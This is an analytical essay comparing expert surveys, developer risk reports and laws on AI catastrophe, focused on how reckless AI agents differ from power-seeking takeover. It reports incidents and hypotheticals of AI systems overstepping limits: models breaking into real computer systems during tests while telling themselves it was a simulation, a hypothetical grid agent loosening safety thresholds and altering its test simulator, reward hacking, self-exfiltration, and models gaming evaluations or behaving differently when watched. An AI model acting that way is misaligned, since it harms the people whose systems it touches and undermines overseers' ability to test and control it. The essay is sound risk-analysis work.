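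A single-choice question also hides how much probability each model gives to the other causes. If every model gave rogue AI a 60% chance of being the cause and organizational failure a 40% chance, every model would choose rogue AI, and the table would show 100% and 0%. The 1% is the share of answers that named organizational failure. It could be far below the probability the models would give if Kauk had asked them to divide 100% among the causes, as Clarke and colleagues asked people to do. This difference in format is one reason the models' answers look so much more lopsided than the specialists'.

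The definition of rogue AI also refers to agents "far more intelligent than humans", so an accident caused by a less capable agent has no obvious category. A model might assign it to the organization that deployed the agent or to the competition that made the organization hurry.

Kauk rightly doesn't treat the answers as independent judgements. The AI Impacts question and its published results may well have been in the training data. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers or forecasters, and others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Models trained on much the same text, by developers who use similar methods to shape their answers, can agree without having 241 separate reasons. Takeover dominates writing about AI extinction, so if a model repeated the usual story, its answer would be rogue AI.

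Some of the results don't look like simple copying. Estimates rose with model price, from about 7% for a typical cheap model to 13% for a typical expensive one. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best guess but raised the upper end of their intervals. Kauk leaves open the possibility that newer models' estimates reflect information about their own abilities, and suggests that developers test this by withholding published estimates from the training data. But price is only a rough stand-in for capability, and more capable models may just be better at reproducing what experts have said. Even if the estimates did reflect such information, they would not help with accidents unless the question distinguished accidents from takeover.

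### Do other surveys ask for a cause?

Several other surveys ask people to compare dangers, but not to explain how AI would cause an existential catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the concerns AI researchers mentioned most often. Malicious use accounted for 10.6%, and "misuse", meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, for 9.9%. These answers show what people worry about in general, and someone who worries most about criminals today may still think an AI takeover is the most likely cause of extinction.

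Surveys of the public usually treat AI as one possible cause of extinction among many. In a US poll, Rethink Priorities asked which threat was most likely to wipe out humanity. An estimated 4% of people chose AI, compared with 8% for a pandemic and 42% for nuclear war. The Existential Risk Observatory let people name three possible causes of extinction by 2100 in their own words, and Rethink Priorities reports that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. Any of these answers could include accidents, as could the entries in Ord's table of risks.

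One poll, by the AI Policy Institute, did ask about accidents and found that 86% of US voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. These voters agreed only that such an event is possible, and they may still think it extremely unlikely. "Accidentally" also covers both a plain malfunction and a reckless agent, and perhaps even a takeover by a system whose developers never meant it to seek power.

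## How likely do experts think catastrophes short of extinction are, by type of failure?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., June 2026), a panel of AI experts estimated, on average, about a 17% chance that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, or 9% if governments and companies take sensible precautions. These estimates are much higher than most forecasts of extinction, largely because the panel's threshold for a catastrophe was much lower. The study gives separate probabilities for different kinds of AI failure, but its misalignment category combines reckless agents with power-seeking ones.

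### How the panel worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people in 37 countries, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about. For example, 125 of them had expertise in misalignment, but only 34 in environmental harm.

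For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The published percentage is the average number of points they gave to the top level. A figure of 17% therefore means that the experts, on average, put the chance of catastrophic harm at 17%, not that 17% of them expect it. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, misleadingly describes the figure as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic".

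They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

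### How bad is "catastrophic"?

The top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, but it also includes harms that are harder to measure, such as a global collapse of democracy. The scale covers ten areas of harm, and MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, says experts were to use the highest level that applied in any of them. A disaster that killed nobody could therefore count as catastrophic.

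The threshold is low enough to include a fairly ordinary power grid accident. On the infrastructure scale, a power cut across one city is minor, one across several cities is severe, and one across several countries is catastrophic. The week-long blackout for 100 million Americans that GovAI describes would affect only one country, but its $100 billion cost would still put it in the top level. By Carlsmith's comparison, $100 billion is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

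The top level has no upper limit, so it includes human extinction. The experts didn't estimate extinction separately from lesser disasters, but most of the 17% is presumably for disasters short of extinction, because forecasters give extinction by 2030 a very low probability.

It is also unclear whether the harm must come from a single disaster. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as "an event", but the survey question asks only about harm over five years. At least one expert doubted that modest measures could keep losses from biased AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years, losses at that rate would reach the $100 billion threshold without any single disaster. Thousands of small accidents could also add up to that much.

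### Four kinds of failure

Four of the 24 risks are especially relevant to accidents.

| Risk | What it covers | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Misaligned behaviour, including reward hacking and power-seeking | About 17% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Mass harm that abilities such as hacking or weapons design make possible, whether through misuse, misalignment or failure | 21.5% | 12% |
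| Lack of capability or robustness | Systems that perform unreliably, especially in critical uses | Roughly 5–18% | 5–10% |
| Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion or cascading failures among AI systems | Roughly 5–18% | 5–10% |

The study's written results give 9% for misalignment with mitigations, eight percentage points lower than under business as usual, which implies about 17% under business as usual. For the last two risks they give only limits. With mitigations, the experts put every risk above 5% and only five above 10%. Neither of these two was among the five, so both were between 5% and 10%. The largest differences between the two scenarios were eight to ten points, so neither risk can have been much above 18% under business as usual.

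The grid agent that loosens safety thresholds to improve its score belongs in the first row, because the definition of that risk explicitly includes reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The agent that burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs repair belongs in the third row. Multi-agent risks would cover several grid agents that together caused a blackout by sending surplus electricity to one another, even if each did what its own utility wanted.

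The dangerous capabilities category overlaps with the others. If an agent disabled a hospital network by breaking into it to finish a task, the disaster would count as misalignment because of the agent's disposition, and as a dangerous capability because of its skill at hacking. Saeri and colleagues place harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident. The 21.5% therefore includes some accidents and a good deal of misuse.

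The experts didn't always keep the categories separate either. One, in a comment that covered robustness, blamed most performance failures in current AI systems on "brittle behavior/misgeneralization". Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but not the situations it meets later, is an example in the definition of misalignment. Another expert, writing about competition between AI developers, gave the example of a rogue AI taking down critical infrastructure. Competition was a separate risk in the survey, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

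### Can the misalignment figure be split?

The experts gave one set of probabilities for all misaligned behaviour, without separating power-seeking from other kinds. Under the definition, misaligned systems may use abilities such as deception "to seek power, self-proliferate, or achieve other goals", and the last phrase is broad enough to include reckless agents. MIT's summary of the findings uses a shorter definition that leaves out reward hacking and "other goals", so someone who read only the summary might think the 17% was an estimate of power-seeking.

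The experts' comments suggest that they had both kinds of disaster in mind. One described a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database while working through a checklist it had written for itself. The expert said the same mistake with US aviation records would cause mayhem, then imagined an AI system in control of laboratory experiments. While trying to solve a problem for people, the system creates a virus that leaks and "kills humanity". This would be an accident, even though it ends in extinction, because the system never seeks power.

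A second expert expected a growing number of narrow agents, each optimising something specific such as profit, user engagement or the running of a power grid. The expert thought these agents would cause many smaller failures that did real economic and social damage. The expert therefore put less probability on the extremes than they would have for a single superintelligence, which would be either aligned or catastrophic.

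Other experts described scenarios much closer to takeover. One expected that misaligned agents could go undetected and carry out long, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This expert thought methods for detecting scheming might prevent a catastrophe before AI systems began to improve themselves. Another rated the companies that supply computing power as extremely vulnerable, because controlling that computing power would help an AI system become more capable and pursue its own goals.

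These comments can't be used to estimate the accident share. Saeri and colleagues chose three to five excerpts for each risk, partly because they made different points, so a minority view could get as much space as a common one. The study may not have recorded most of the experts' reasons. The feedback screen it reproduces for misalignment has 12 comments, about a tenth of the number of people who claimed expertise in that risk.

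The study's data are public, but reanalysing the ratings wouldn't show how likely experts think each type of failure is, because nobody gave separate probabilities for reckless and power-seeking systems. An expert who expected only accidents and one who expected only attempted takeovers could both have entered 17%.

The effect of mitigations doesn't separate accidents from power-seeking either. The eight-point fall could come from better testing, which might prevent many accidents, or from closer monitoring, which might stop more attempts to gain power. Saeri and colleagues add that the risks with the highest probabilities had the most room to fall. A large drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts consider a risk easy to reduce.

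### Why can't the probabilities be added?

The study's five most severe risks are dangerous capabilities, competition, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their probabilities under business as usual add up to about 90%. Including misalignment brings the total to about 107%, which is impossible for a probability.

The total is too high because one disaster can count under several headings, as it can in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. If a utility rushed the grid agent into service and regulators didn't check it, experts on misalignment, competition and failures of governance could each include the resulting blackout in their estimates.

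Even without double counting, the risks are unlikely to be independent, because a world that neglects AI safety would probably have more disasters of every kind. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they always led to catastrophe together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

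The study is inconsistent about whether its categories can overlap. Its supplement says the list of risks was designed to be mutually exclusive and to cover everything. A note in the main text says each documented risk was placed under the most relevant heading, without treating the headings as mutually exclusive. The second account fits the definitions better, since two of them explicitly include misaligned systems.

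Adding the estimates for misalignment and dangerous capabilities raises the same problem. The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the two could be as low as 21.5%, if every misalignment catastrophe also involves a dangerous capability, or as high as 38.5%, if none does. This range also assumes that the two sets of answers are consistent, although they came from partly different groups of people.

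### Are the estimates too high?

The survey's estimates may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and that people may worry most about the risks they specialise in. Of the 826 experts whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. The panellists were also specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

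The format may have raised the numbers further. Someone with no idea how severe the harm would be might spread the 100 points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the average for dangerous capabilities. Experts also had to use the highest level reached in any of the ten areas, which gave them more ways to justify a catastrophic rating.

The published figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean answer to the general question was more than three times the median. A few high answers may also have raised the means here, because the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the extremes. Saeri and colleagues list misalignment and dangerous capabilities among the risks that experts disagreed about more, since there is no historical record to anchor the estimates.

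The estimate for environmental harm also calls for caution. Even with mitigations, the experts gave such harm a 12% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. On the environmental scale, that level means devastation across a continent, although a large enough financial loss would also count. One expert who named the environment as a top concern said the danger was already severe without AI. If others took the same view, some may have rated the whole problem and not just the part AI adds.

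A new panel might also have reason to give higher figures. In July 2026, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Saeri and colleagues had finished their last round eight months earlier, so their experts couldn't take the incident into account.

### How do the figures compare with forecasting tournaments?

Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". This is a very loose standard, since any probability from about 2% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 17%. The Metaculus forecast they cite is for AI causing a thousand deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its death threshold is a thousand times lower than the panel's, and its loss threshold is twice as high.

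They find the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament harder to compare with the panel. Even the tournament's AI experts gave a median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 that was about a fiftieth of the panel's figure for misalignment alone. But the tournament required about 800 times as many deaths as the panel did, and it didn't count financial losses. The difference in thresholds might explain the whole gap, or the panel might also be too pessimistic. Settling this would require forecasts from both groups at the same threshold.

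The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel thought a smaller AI disaster was more likely than not by the end of 2050. But 50 deaths were enough to count as such a disaster, and the deadline was twenty years later than the Delphi panel's.

### Where the 24 risks come from

Saeri and colleagues took their categories from *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of risks by Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT. The repository drew on 43 existing classifications of AI risk when Saeri and colleagues designed the survey, and has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues sort these risks into seven broad domains and 24 narrower types. The Delphi panel rated the narrower types.

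The repository also classifies the causes of risks by entity (who or what causes the harm, such as a person or an AI system), intent (whether the harm is intentional), and timing (when it arises). Slattery and colleagues coded 1,480 of the risks (86%) this way. Another 136 didn't come with enough information, and 87 didn't meet the repository's definition of a risk. One document, for instance, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was itself a risk.

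The classification by intent can't separate accidents from takeovers, for the same reason that Chin's intent scale can't. Its unintentional category also includes plain malfunctions and privacy leaks. Even the grid agent is hard to classify, since it loosens the safety thresholds on purpose but doesn't intend the blackout. Finding accidents in the repository would require reading each description and checking it for power-seeking.

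The share of documented risks with a particular cause doesn't measure how likely that cause is to lead to harm. A risk enters the repository because somebody has written about it, and later documents often repeat the risks in earlier ones. If forty documents described a takeover and four described a reckless agent, takeover would have ten times as many entries, but it wouldn't necessarily be ten times as likely. An author can also split one danger into several entries, and a minor harm counts as much as human extinction.

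How much a risk worried the Delphi panel could differ widely from how severe the panel rated it. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth out of 24, but it came twentieth in the severity ratings.

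## Do developers' risk reports and official assessments count reckless agents?

AI developers also assess the dangers of their own models, usually with ratings such as "low" instead of percentages. Anthropic, which publishes a risk report every three to six months, counts harm that a reckless agent causes unintentionally, but mainly when that harm makes a later AI catastrophe more likely. An agent that blacked out half a continent might therefore not affect the rating.

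### From "inadvertently" to "side-effect"

Anthropic began with a pilot covering the models it had deployed by summer 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. In the full pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said its evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that requires a model to act reliably for a long time without being caught, but "less reassurance" about harm from one-off actions. A takeover would probably need sustained effort, while a reckless agent could do its damage with one command, so the evidence was weaker for the kind of harm that accidents involve.

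The first regular report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, has the widest definition of sabotage. It defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of future catastrophe. One example is a model that distorts safety findings "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". Anthropic says a model might do such things because it pursues dangerous goals persistently, pursues them only in some situations, or makes "more innocent mistakes" when the stakes are high. The definition therefore covers both reckless agents and plain malfunctions.

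The analysis that follows is narrower. Anthropic says it focuses mainly on "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that would influence a model consistently across a wide range of interactions. It argues that experience with earlier models makes such goals unlikely, that its tests found none, and that the model could not have undermined those tests. All of this could be true of the grid agent, because its faults are a poor measure of success and too little concern for the effects of improving its score, not a dangerous goal.

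In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dropped the word "inadvertently" from the definition, but its longer description of the threat still covers some unintended harm. That description includes actions that are contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave) or self-evidently undesirable, whether the model intends the extra risk or the risk "occurs as a side-effect of a misaligned action". It excludes "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse. The April update therefore counts reckless agents but not malfunctions, much as Shah and colleagues do when they separate mistakes from misalignment.

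The definition in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* doesn't include "inadvertently" either. According to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report's definition of "harm-inducing" includes unintended harm, but honest mistakes remain outside the threat model.

| Edition | Does unintended harm from misalignment count? | Do honest mistakes count? | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
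| February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Yes, as a side effect | No | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Yes, in the definition of "harm-inducing" | No | Low |

### The harm has to come later

Anthropic's threat model covers actions that make some future catastrophe more likely. In both February and April, the company prioritized versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. A reckless agent that spoiled the results of safety research could qualify, because developers might rely on those results when building a more dangerous model.

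The grid agent does its harm immediately. Its blackout could kill a great many people without making a later AI catastrophe more likely, and might even make one less likely if governments responded with stricter rules, as some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. The severity threshold is also high. In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic says that "catastrophic risk" generally refers to harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A week-long blackout affecting 100 million Americans probably wouldn't meet that standard.

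The specific pathways point in the same direction. The August report has eight:

- general underperformance on safety research
- targeted undermining of safety research
- code backdoors that help future misaligned models
- poisoning of future models' training data
- self-exfiltration, in which a model gets out of its developer's systems and operates by itself
- a persistent rogue deployment inside the company
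- undermining of research at other AI developers
- undermining of decisions in major governments

The February list was essentially the same. The April list left out the last two, because Mythos Preview was not available to the general public. None of the three lists includes an agent that damages a power grid, a hospital network or a biology laboratory while doing its job there.

### How the August report divides the risk

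In August, Anthropic set out its argument as a sum. The total is the catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations in its models, after safeguards have prevented what they can. It has three parts:

total = listed pathways + unlisted pathways + engineered misalignment

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system creates on purpose, for instance by corrupting training data. The other two parts cover misalignment that nobody intended. Anthropic then divides the risk from the listed pathways into three more parts:

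listed pathways = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, in which case training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each of the three parts is a product:

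risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic rates the probability of known misalignment as high, because it has seen examples, but expects it to cause little catastrophic harm. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It also expects little harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment, though with less confidence.

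This sum includes a disaster caused by a reckless agent only if the agent was misaligned. In the definition thezvi quotes, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the constitution. The grid agent meets this definition if it understood what the safety thresholds were for. If it didn't, the blackout was an honest mistake and isn't counted. Like the misalignment category in the Delphi study, the definition covers both reckless and power-seeking systems.

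Whether a disaster counts also depends on where it happened. If a reckless agent at an AI developer spoiled a series of safety experiments to make them look successful, that would be known misalignment on a listed pathway. Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low partly because the misalignment it has observed consists of models trying too hard to do well at their tasks. That is a good reason to worry less about takeover, but not about the grid agent, which is also trying to do well at its task.

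If the same kind of agent caused a disaster at an electricity company, it would fall under unlisted pathways. For these, Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that its eight pathways are sufficient. thezvi disagrees, because a developer learns little about how it would handle a ninth danger by preparing for the eight on its own list. The objection is especially strong for accidents, since a reckless agent can do harm wherever people give it valuable equipment to operate.

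thezvi also complains that the threat model concentrates on intentional harm and neglects harm that is incidental to what an AI system wants. The main example is a series of failures at OpenAI that led up to the breach of Hugging Face. Much of the damage there was incidental, according to thezvi, including damage to the company's own training process. The criticism is fair as a description of where Anthropic puts its effort, but not of its definitions, which do include unintended harm.

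According to thezvi, Nate Soares, who gave the highest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, has raised a problem with excluding mistakes. An AI system might carelessly set up other agents or train a new model, and the systems it produces might be misaligned. The first system's error is an honest mistake, but the result is misalignment, so the sum would only partly cover a disaster that began this way.

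### Why did the rating rise to "low"?

The rating rose in two steps. In April, Anthropic said the risk was higher than for previous models because Mythos Preview was much more capable, worked more autonomously and was better at getting around restrictions. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't consider these errors a significant danger at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models.

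thezvi reports that Anthropic's separate claims in August implied a very low risk from the listed pathways, but that the company chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Anthropic also rated the risk from engineered misalignment as low, so the overall rating could not be lower than that. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. The two explanations are compatible, since such incidents are a good reason to be less certain. SiliconANGLE is the weaker source, though, because it confuses the report's threat models and describes the misalignment threat as a category of smaller hazards.

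Neither explanation means that Anthropic estimated the risk of accidents and found that it had risen. Anthropic comes closest to rating accidents when it claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, but that claim also covers other kinds of misbehaviour.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently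 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Limited capability protects people from takeover better than from accidents. To take over, a system must defeat everyone who tries to stop it, but to cause an accident, the grid agent needs only the skill to maintain grid software and permission to change it. If the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, that is least reassuring for agents that already have dangerous access.

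### What reckless behaviour has Anthropic observed?

The clearest cases are four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the test instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models also lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released models, as is standard for such tests.

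Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, which would be a natural explanation because the models had been told that nothing was real. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When researchers edited the transcript to make this evidence clearer, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely, but Anthropic found that it still took offensive actions. This is stronger evidence of recklessness than the original incident.

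The models' actions also stayed narrow in scope, since they never stopped trying to solve the exercises. Breaking into a computer to finish an exercise could count as seeking power under Carlsmith's broad definition, but the incidents are better described as reckless because the models didn't use the access to gain lasting influence or avoid correction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems. One is a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which is the defining trait of a reckless agent. The other is motivated reasoning, which seems a fair description of a model that keeps telling itself it is in a simulation.

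Milder cases are more varied. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

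In a June progress report, METR (2026) plots incidents by "overreach", meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended, and by how deceptive the agent was. A purely reckless agent would score high on overreach and low on deception, while a system preparing a takeover would probably score high on both. The grid agent would be somewhere in between, because it altered the simulator meant to test its code.

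There is some evidence that current models are mostly reckless rather than power-seeking. A contributor to a forum discussion, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, says that today's systems generally don't try to influence the world beyond their task, for instance by quietly steering money towards causes they like. Another contributor disputes parts of this account, citing the behaviour of Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic reported that while training Mythos Preview it had seen no clear case of a deceptive or highly surprising action that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task. It also checked whether any of its training tasks would reward gaining resources or influence, and found none that scored highly.

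Anthropic has also measured how often its models act destructively. According to AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the final version of Mythos Preview attempted destructive actions in 0.3% of cases, and a separate study of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, found the model less destructive than Opus 4.6.

### Why aren't such rates probabilities of catastrophe?

A rate of 0.3% means that a model attempted something destructive in about three of every thousand cases. It doesn't mean that the model has a 0.3% chance of causing a disaster. To get from one number to the other, a forecaster would need at least two more:

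expected disasters per year = risky tasks per year × rate of reckless action × chance that a reckless action ends in disaster

Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a year in which a disaster is possible, and act recklessly in 3% of them, or 30,000. If one in a billion of those reckless actions ends in catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.00003 a year. If one in a million does, the expected number is 0.03. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often reckless actions lead to anything close to a catastrophe.

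Even the rate depends on which transcripts researchers count. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the original search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, more than two thousand times lower than the first rate. The rate is lower because most of the transcripts in the larger search gave the models no comparable opportunity to do harm, not because the models were safer.

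Tests can also make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Running a model without its usual safeguards, as in the cybersecurity tests, tends to raise the rate. Models that suspect they are being tested may behave better, which tends to lower it. In August, Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its assessment, since models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training taught it to game the benchmark. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which she says has no settled methods of measurement, but a test of recklessness could have the same problem.

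The risk from reckless agents can rise even if they act recklessly on a smaller share of tasks. If a new model were reckless a tenth as often per risky task as the old one, but people gave it twenty times as many risky tasks, the number of reckless actions would double. AISTR makes a similar point about severity, which is that failures can get worse even as average behaviour improves if people rely more heavily on a more powerful model. Agents that share a model may also fail at the same time. If every electricity company used the same reckless agent, the blackouts might all happen in one afternoon, which would be much worse than the same number spread over a decade.

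In April, Anthropic thought that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts would be unlikely to cause serious harm at current levels of capability, because it wouldn't be coherent, strategic or covert. It saw the main danger as a rare misaligned action that something might trigger just when the action could have a large effect, and expected such coincidences to be "rare, but possible". This is a strong argument that a takeover is unlikely, since a single lapse would seldom be enough to cause one. The argument is weaker for accidents, because an accident needs only one such coincidence, and there are more opportunities for one every time somebody connects an agent to important equipment.

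### Do other developers' frameworks count accidents?

Independent assessments of several developers have concentrated on deliberate harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assesses the risk of rogue deployment. A summary from METR describes the subject as agents "intentionally causing harm within an AI company" and divides the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The grid agent would have the means and the opportunity but no motive, so its blackout would fall outside the assessment even if the electricity company belonged to one of the four developers.

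The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm broadly, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. GovAI's $100 billion blackout would fall below the financial threshold but could still qualify if enough people died. However, under the framework, OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs mainly by measuring its abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An agent with modest abilities in all three could still be reckless with a power grid.

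Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, covers misalignment more narrowly. Its section on the subject covers whether a model can reason well enough about its situation, and act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. The grid agent might never reach that level, but it would still count as misaligned under Shah and colleagues' definition. Google DeepMind's broader safety strategy therefore includes accidents that its framework for managing severe risks could miss.

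### The International AI Safety Report and the law

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under malfunctions, it discusses reliability failures, such as invented information, faulty code and misleading advice, separately from loss of control. It adds that reliability failures are more dangerous in agents because agents act autonomously, which gives people less time to step in.

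Neither heading fits a reckless agent well. A blackout that engineers can end by switching off the agent isn't a loss of control. It is closer to a reliability failure, but the agent isn't unreliable in the ordinary sense, because it would loosen the thresholds every time. The best reading is that an accident would count as a malfunction, usually a reliability failure. The expert group gives no probability for either heading, so we can't work out how much risk it assigns to accidents and how much to takeover.

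California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a much lower severity threshold. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Anthropic says in its February footnote that it doesn't use this definition in its risk reports and addresses the act's requirements separately.

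SB 53 also limits how the harm can come about. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

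None of these requires the model to seek power. If a reckless agent broke into a hospital network to finish a task and more than 50 people died, the incident would probably count as a cyberattack. The grid agent is harder to classify because it had permission to change the software it changed. California law treats some killings as murder when the killer consciously disregarded a danger to life, so a lawyer could argue that the agent's actions would be murder if a person had committed them. A lawyer could also argue that the agent evaded the company's control by altering the simulator. If both arguments failed, a blackout that killed thousands of people would not be a catastrophic risk under the act.

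The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 before later amendments, came closer to describing a reckless agent. It covered harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. One qualifying cause was an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". Under that wording, the grid agent's blackout could have counted even if no one showed that the agent wanted power or meant to hurt people.

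## What share of misalignment risk do the sources imply for accidents?

None of the estimates, surveys and risk reports described so far gives the share of misalignment risk that comes from accidents, though several contain enough numbers to limit or illustrate it. The tightest limit comes from two estimates by Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, which imply that accidents make up at most 14–25% of existential risk from misalignment. No source gives a useful limit for lesser catastrophes, where the share could plausibly be above half.

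*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, comes closest to giving a share. Assuming that people build AGI by 2070, it puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 5.7% from loss of control and 6.0% from other AI-related causes. Loss of control covers both power-seeking, which the essay puts at just under 5% at most, and misalignment that doesn't necessarily involve power-seeking. Subtracting the power-seeking figure leaves at least 0.7 percentage points for misalignment without power-seeking, or about 12% of the loss-of-control total.

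That 12% isn't the share of risk from accidents. One of the essay's examples, in which automated military systems unintentionally escalate a conflict, could well be an accident. Another is closer to a takeover, with a fast-growing machine economy using up the farmland and drinking water people need after they have lost the power to stop it. The essay also defines loss of control as a failure to limit, steer or stop an AI system, so a grid agent that engineers switch off after a minute might not count. If power-seeking AI worsens public debate and a nuclear war follows, the essay attributes the whole disaster to power-seeking.

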